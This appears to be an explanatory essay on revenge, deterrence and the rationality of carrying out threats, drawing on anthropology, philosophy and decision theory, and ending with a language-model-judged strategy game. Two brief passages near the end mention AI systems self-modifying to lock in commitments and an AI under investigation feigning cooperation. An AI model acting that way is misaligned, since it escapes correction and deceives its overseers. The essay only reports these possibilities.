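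Fouka and Schläpfer estimated how much each society relies on revenge from how often it appears in traditional stories. Among children of immigrants in Europe, those whose parents came from countries with more revenge in their stories than the host country were more likely to say they belonged to a group that suffered discrimination. Conflict between governments and ethnic groups in Africa and Asia was also more likely when the two sides' stories differed more in how often they featured revenge. A one standard deviation increase in this difference raised the probability of conflict by 0.25 standard deviations. Neither differences in how often stories featured violence or cheating nor reliance on herding explained these results. But traditional stories may not reflect how people judge one another today.

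### Do killers have more children?

If natural selection favoured vengeful men, they should have left more descendants, at least in societies without police or courts. In 1988 the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported evidence of this among the Yanomamö of the Amazon rainforest, whose villages raided one another to avenge earlier deaths. Men who had taken part in a killing averaged 1.6 wives and 4.9 children, compared with 0.6 wives and 1.6 children for other men.

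Much of this difference is due to age, since older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. But among men over 40, killers still had about 7 children and others about 4.2. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that village leaders, who had more wives for other reasons, might account for part of the gap, and that Chagnon had counted only living men. Leaving out the dead could reverse the result. If half of all killers died young after having one child and the rest had seven, killers would average four children, fewer than the 4.2 of men who stayed out of raids and survived.

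In 2009, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues published a study of the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. The researchers interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors, including some who had died. The fiercest warriors had no more wives than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to adulthood.

Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain why the two peoples differed. Yanomamö feuds had long pauses in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. Waorani raids came with little time between them, and raiders often killed whole families, so a warrior's enemies could take revenge on his children.

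Neither study isolates the effect of a readiness to retaliate. Both measured how often men took part in killings, including attacks as well as revenge. A vengeful reputation, however, benefits a man most when it keeps others from attacking him at all. But the Waorani case shows that a widespread readiness for revenge doesn't guarantee deterrence. Waorani raiders knew that their victims' relatives would try to avenge them, and still kept raiding. Each act of revenge gave the other side a new death to avenge, and many raiders may have believed that their enemies would attack whatever they did.

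## Is it rational to carry out a costly threat?

People who are angry enough retaliate without asking whether it is worthwhile, but a calm person whose threat has failed to deter must decide whether to carry it out. Retaliating may be worthwhile if the coercer could return or if others are watching. Philosophers have mostly argued about a harder case, in which the coercer has already done the harm, the two will not meet again, and retaliation can achieve nothing.

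### One threat, judged twice

Suppose a coercer can take a good worth 4, which the target can't recover. The target could then retaliate, losing another 2 and making the coercer lose 6, which would leave the coercer with 4 − 6 = −2. These are the payoffs of the deterrence game. The two will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened. The coercer judges correctly 90% of the time whether the target intends to retaliate, and takes the good only if it thinks the target doesn't.

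| Target | Average payoff, judged beforehand | Payoff if the coercer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to retaliate and does | 3.4 | −2 |
| Intends to retaliate but relents | 3.6 | 0 |
| Never intends to retaliate | 0.4 | 0 |

The target can't plan to follow the second row. If it expects to relent, it doesn't really intend to retaliate, and the coercer will probably notice. That leaves a payoff of 3.4 with the intention to retaliate or 0.4 without it, so the target should want to have the intention. But if the coercer takes the good anyway, the target loses 2 by retaliating and gains nothing.

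Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, used the example of a nuclear-armed nation to illustrate this conflict. The nation believes that only a real intention to retaliate will prevent a nuclear attack, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

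Kavka's main question is a moral one. It seems right for the nation to form the intention but wrong to act on it, yet most people believe it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka answers that an intention usually matters only because it leads to an act. A deterrent intention also affects what someone else does, and if it works, the act never happens.

The same conflict arises for a target that cares only about its own payoffs. According to Kavka, a fully rational agent can't form the intention to carry out a threat by willpower alone. To intend something rationally, it must be ready to do it because of the reasons for doing it, and this target sees no reason to give up 2 for nothing. So this target averages 0.4, while a vengeful one averages 3.4.

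The target could hand the decision to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka adds that it could try to become vengeful itself, much as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. In the nuclear case this means deliberately becoming a worse person, and Kavka concludes that it could be morally right to try. But Kavka expects that few real cases would require this, because bluffing usually has a reasonable chance of working.

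### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliation can be rational even in this case. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the target's aims best, so it is rational to form it. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. Kavka agrees that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, but he holds that retaliating is irrational and concludes that a rational agent can't form the intention.

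On Gauthier's view, a target that loses 2 by retaliating is following a policy worth 3.4, and it knew from the start that it might have to retaliate. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) similarly holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

MacIntosh discusses an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej. Even if an act is rational when it comes from the best disposition to have, which disposition is best can change. Before the coercer acts, a disposition to retaliate is worth 3.4 and a disposition not to is worth 0.4. Once the coercer has taken the good, they are worth −2 and 0, so the target should abandon the disposition to retaliate. Gauthier would say that this counts the failure of deterrence twice, because the figure of 3.4 already allows for it. MacIntosh replies that this figure also included a chance of deterring the coercer, which no longer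 exists.

Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only if an earlier commitment ensures that the target will carry out its threat. But such a target has no decision left to make, so this doesn't tell us what a target that can still choose should do.

### Parfit's robber and Lewis's two acts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit, who rejected Gauthier's view, develops an idea of Schelling's into a story about a robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family anyway, so that they can't identify him. He takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, then says that he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. The robber can no longer get anything by threatening him and may as well leave. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because it was rational to take the drug,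 but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

In the numerical example, the target should take a drug that would make it vengeful, because its average payoff would rise from 0.4 to 3.4. If the coercer took the good anyway, the target would lose another 2 by retaliating. Retaliating would be irrational at that point, even though the target had good reason to risk having to do it.

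Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, reaches a similar conclusion without using the drug example. Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are separate acts, so we can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Lewis finds it sad, but not contradictory, that the right act may cause the wrong one. He sees someone who protects a country by becoming ready to commit a massacre as a mixture of good and evil, and he sees no need for a single verdict on the whole person.

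Lewis also considers a point in Gauthier's favour. A target can't create an intention by muttering "I shall retaliate". It would have to give itself something like a desire to retaliate, which retaliating would then satisfy. Lewis answers that if the new desire conflicts with everything else the target wants, retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense. MacIntosh goes further, arguing that rational agents should change their preferences when their present preferences give them reason to. MacIntosh thinks a target can therefore be rationally required to acquire a taste for revenge, which anger can also produce.

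All these philosophers agree that the target would benefit from intending to retaliate. Their disagreement matters if the target finds at the last moment that it can still reconsider. Parfit and Lewis would say that it should not retaliate, while Gauthier's 1984 view implies that it should.

### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up part of his earlier position after comparing threats with assurances. In his example, a farmer whose crops ripen first gets a neighbour's help by sincerely promising to help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has nothing to gain by keeping his word. But even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. Gauthier therefore thinks it rational for the farmer to help.

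Most failed threats don't pass this test. A target that retaliates in the numerical example ends up with −2, but it would have expected 0.4 if it had never intended to retaliate. Retaliating is therefore irrational, and a rational target that foresees this can't sincerely make the threat.

A threat can still pass the test as part of a wider policy. Suppose the target will face ten such coercers and adopts a policy of retaliating against any that take its goods. It can expect to keep nine goods and retaliate once, for a total of 34, compared with 4 if it never intends to retaliate. Even after retaliating, it is much better off than without the policy. On Gauthier's view, it should therefore carry out the threat even against the tenth coercer with nobody watching, whereas a target that fought only for its reputation would stop then because it would have nobody left to deter.

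But Vorobej's objection applies here too. At the tenth encounter, the target will keep its earlier gains whether or not it retaliates.

Gauthier also excludes *apocalyptic threats*. Suppose the target would lose 200 by retaliating, but the threat fails only 1% of the time. Making the threat is then worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 200 = 1.96 on average. But if the threat failed, the target would lose far more by carrying it out than it could gain from the whole policy. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

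### Rational when deterred, irrational when deterring

Political scientists want to predict whether a state will carry out its threats, as well as judge whether it should. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare criticizes many of them for treating the same state as both rational and irrational. They often model two nuclear powers with the game of Chicken, in which each side would rather give in than fight. Peace is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by attacking a rival that it expects to give in. To explain why the Cold War stayed peaceful, theorists had to assume that each power was rational when responding to its rival's threats but irrational when threatening mutual destruction.

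Zagare and the game theorist D. Marc Kilgour developed an alternative that requires subgame perfection throughout and lets states differ in what they want. They consider whether a threat is credible and also whether it is *capable*, meaning that the other side would rather keep the status quo than fight.

In one of their games, the coercer can make a demand, and the target can concede or resist. If the target resists, the coercer can back down or fight. The table shows three versions. Each pair of numbers shows how the coercer and then the target rank an outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

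| Version | No demand | Target concedes | Coercer backs down | Fight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Fight |
| B | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | No demand |
| C | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Target concedes |

In version A, the target's threat is credible, but the coercer would rather fight than accept the status quo, so deterrence fails. In version B, both sides would rather give in than fight. The target can safely resist because it knows the coercer would back down, and the coercer, foreseeing this, makes no demand. Version C is the same as B except that the coercer would rather fight than back down, so the target concedes. Whether deterrence works can therefore depend as much on the coercer's willingness to fight as on the target's.

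The theory also implies that making war more destructive helps deterrence only up to a point, because a threat must be harmful enough to deter but not so harmful that nobody would carry it out. Zagare therefore favours small nuclear arsenals over the capacity to destroy an enemy many times over. He cites a 2011 statistical study by Stephen Quackenbush that generally supports the theory's predictions.

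Perfect deterrence theory doesn't help the target in the numerical example, because that target's threat isn't credible.

### Choosing a policy before the threat

Two newer theories of rational choice could justify retaliation even by a target with no taste for revenge. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells agents to follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned what situation they were in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. It tells agents to consider how their decisions are logically correlated with those of others, as well as what their decisions cause (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). If a coercer predicts a target by working through the target's own reasoning, both should reach the same answer, so a target that decides to retaliate through that reasoning can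 expect the coercer to have foreseen it.

Both theories favour retaliation in the numerical example, because the policy of retaliating is worth 3.4 and the policy of not retaliating is worth 0.4. But this depends on how well the coercer predicts. If it is right with probability a, the two policies are worth

4a − 2(1 − a) and 4(1 − a)

Retaliating is the better policy only if a is above 60%. If the coercer is guessing (a = 50%), retaliating is worth 1 and not retaliating is worth 2.

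The same reasoning can support a refusal to pay blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can release information that would do $1 million of damage to both herself and her victim. She demands $1,000 and makes the threat only if she predicts the victim will pay. If her predictions are perfect, someone who would refuse never receives the threat.

If she sometimes makes mistakes, refusing is riskier. Suppose she is right with probability a and always carries out her threat if the victim refuses. For a demand of d and a threatened harm of h, refusing is the better policy only if

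a > h/(h + d)

She must be right more than 99.9% of the time if the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $1 million, but 71% is enough if the demand is 4 and the threatened harm is 10. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that refusing is poor advice for someone already facing blackmail. People who refuse may rarely receive threats, but this victim has received one and could avoid ruin by paying.

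A policy of refusing also can't deter coercers who threaten everyone regardless. Suppose the demand is 4, the harm is 10, and the other coercers correctly predict a target's response 90% of the time. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than about 30% of coercers threaten everyone. If more do, paying is better. A target that could recognise these coercers would do best to pay them and refuse the rest. But coercers who make predictions would then have a reason to stop, or to pretend that they had.

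### When both sides can commit

A target can commit itself to refusing to give in, hoping that coercers will take this into account and leave it alone. But a coercer can also commit itself to making threats whatever the target's policy is, hoping that the target will give in as a result.

Suppose two parties can divide 10 units if they agree, and each can secretly commit beforehand to accepting no less than 7. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If neither does, each gets 5. If both do, each gets nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 40% of the time, so both commit 16% of the time. Each averages 4.2, less than the 5 it would get if neither could commit.

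If commitments are visible, each party wants to commit first. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this as the problem of *commitment races*. Someone who learns that a rival has already committed has a reason to give in, so committing before finding out what the rival has done can be an advantage. But parties that commit early have had little time to consider the consequences. Kokotajlo raised the problem for AI systems, which might be able to modify themselves so that they could not go back on a commitment.

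A party that resolves to refuse all threats must also decide what counts as one. One possible test is whether the other side would do what it announces even if the announcement had no effect. For example, a customer that says it will leave unless the price falls is giving a useful warning if it has found a cheaper supplier, but is making a threat if it has no better offer and would lose by leaving.

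But by this test, someone who vows to refuse 4 units out of 10 is also making a threat, because refusing would leave both sides with nothing. Many people would say this person was only insisting on a fair share. So to tell a threat from a hard bargain, we also need a view about what each side is entitled to, and the two sides may disagree about that.

### Refusing unfair offers by chance

In fiction about an invented society called dath ilan, Yudkowsky describes a way to resist unfair offers without refusing all of them. The responder rejects an unfair offer just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

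Suppose the proposer offers 4 of the 10 units and keeps 6, and the responder thinks an equal split is fair. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer averages 6p. A fair offer would get the proposer 5, so the low offer gains it nothing extra if p is at most 5/6, or about 83%. If the responder accepts 80% of the time, the proposer averages 4.8 and does better to offer an equal split. The table shows this maximum acceptance probability for several offers.

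| Proposer keeps | Highest chance of acceptance | Responder's average at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 |

This method reduces the losses from honest disagreements. If the proposer sincerely believes it deserves 5.5 units, the responder needs to refuse only about 9% of the time. If each side instead insisted on its own idea of fairness, they would never reach a deal.

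The target of a threat can use the same method against a coercer. The fair amount is 0, because a coercer deserves nothing for making a threat. Suppose the coercer demands 4 and loses 2 if it has to carry out its threat. As in the deterrence game, the target must refuse at least two-thirds of the time to make the threat unprofitable. If the coercer loses nothing by carrying out its threat, even a small chance of payment makes the threat profitable, so the target must always refuse.

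Refusing by chance doesn't remove the original difficulty, because a responder offered 4 would get 4 by accepting but averages only 3.3 by leaving the decision to chance. For the threat to work, the proposer must believe that the responder will follow this rule. Responders in ultimatum games may already be convincing enough, since they reject very low offers more often than the rule requires.

### Strategies that everyone can read

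Glass's game shows what can happen when players can read one another's strategies and must follow their own. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The recipient can't respond, but every player takes both roles. Each strategy is a short text, and the dictator's choice can depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and works out what the dictator's strategy requires.

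Glass assumes that extra units matter less to players who already have many. The dictator gets a payoff of 3.43 by sharing and 4.11 by taking, while the recipient gets 3.43 or nothing. A player therefore gives up 0.68 by sharing, but gains about five times as much whenever someone shares with it. Glass compared nine strategies, including these five:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
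| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Selfish takes regardless of the recipient's strategy, so no recipient could stop it, but a readable strategy can give people a reason not to choose Selfish. The result also depends on the payoffs. If every unit were equally valuable, sharing would create no overall gain, and Selfish could do as well as the leading conditional strategies.

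Kavka's problem doesn't arise in this game, because a player can't publish a threat and then relent. The language model applies the text as written. The game therefore shows what visible commitments can achieve, but not whether a player who could reconsider should honour them.

Making strategies visible doesn't guarantee peace either. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards Selfish by sharing with everyone. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The two strategies therefore take from each other, each enforcing a rule that the other breaks, although both are willing to share with other cooperators.

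When two Mirrors meet, each shares only if the other would, so their texts are consistent with either both sharing or both taking. The language model chose sharing, which Glass thinks is probably what the author of such a strategy would want. Two other models agreed with more than 96% of the first model's decisions across the tournament.

Strategies can also be too hard to read. In a 2013 tournament in which programs could inspect one another's code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Outside such games, players can misrepresent their strategies. Glass notes that an AI system under investigation may be trying to look cooperative.
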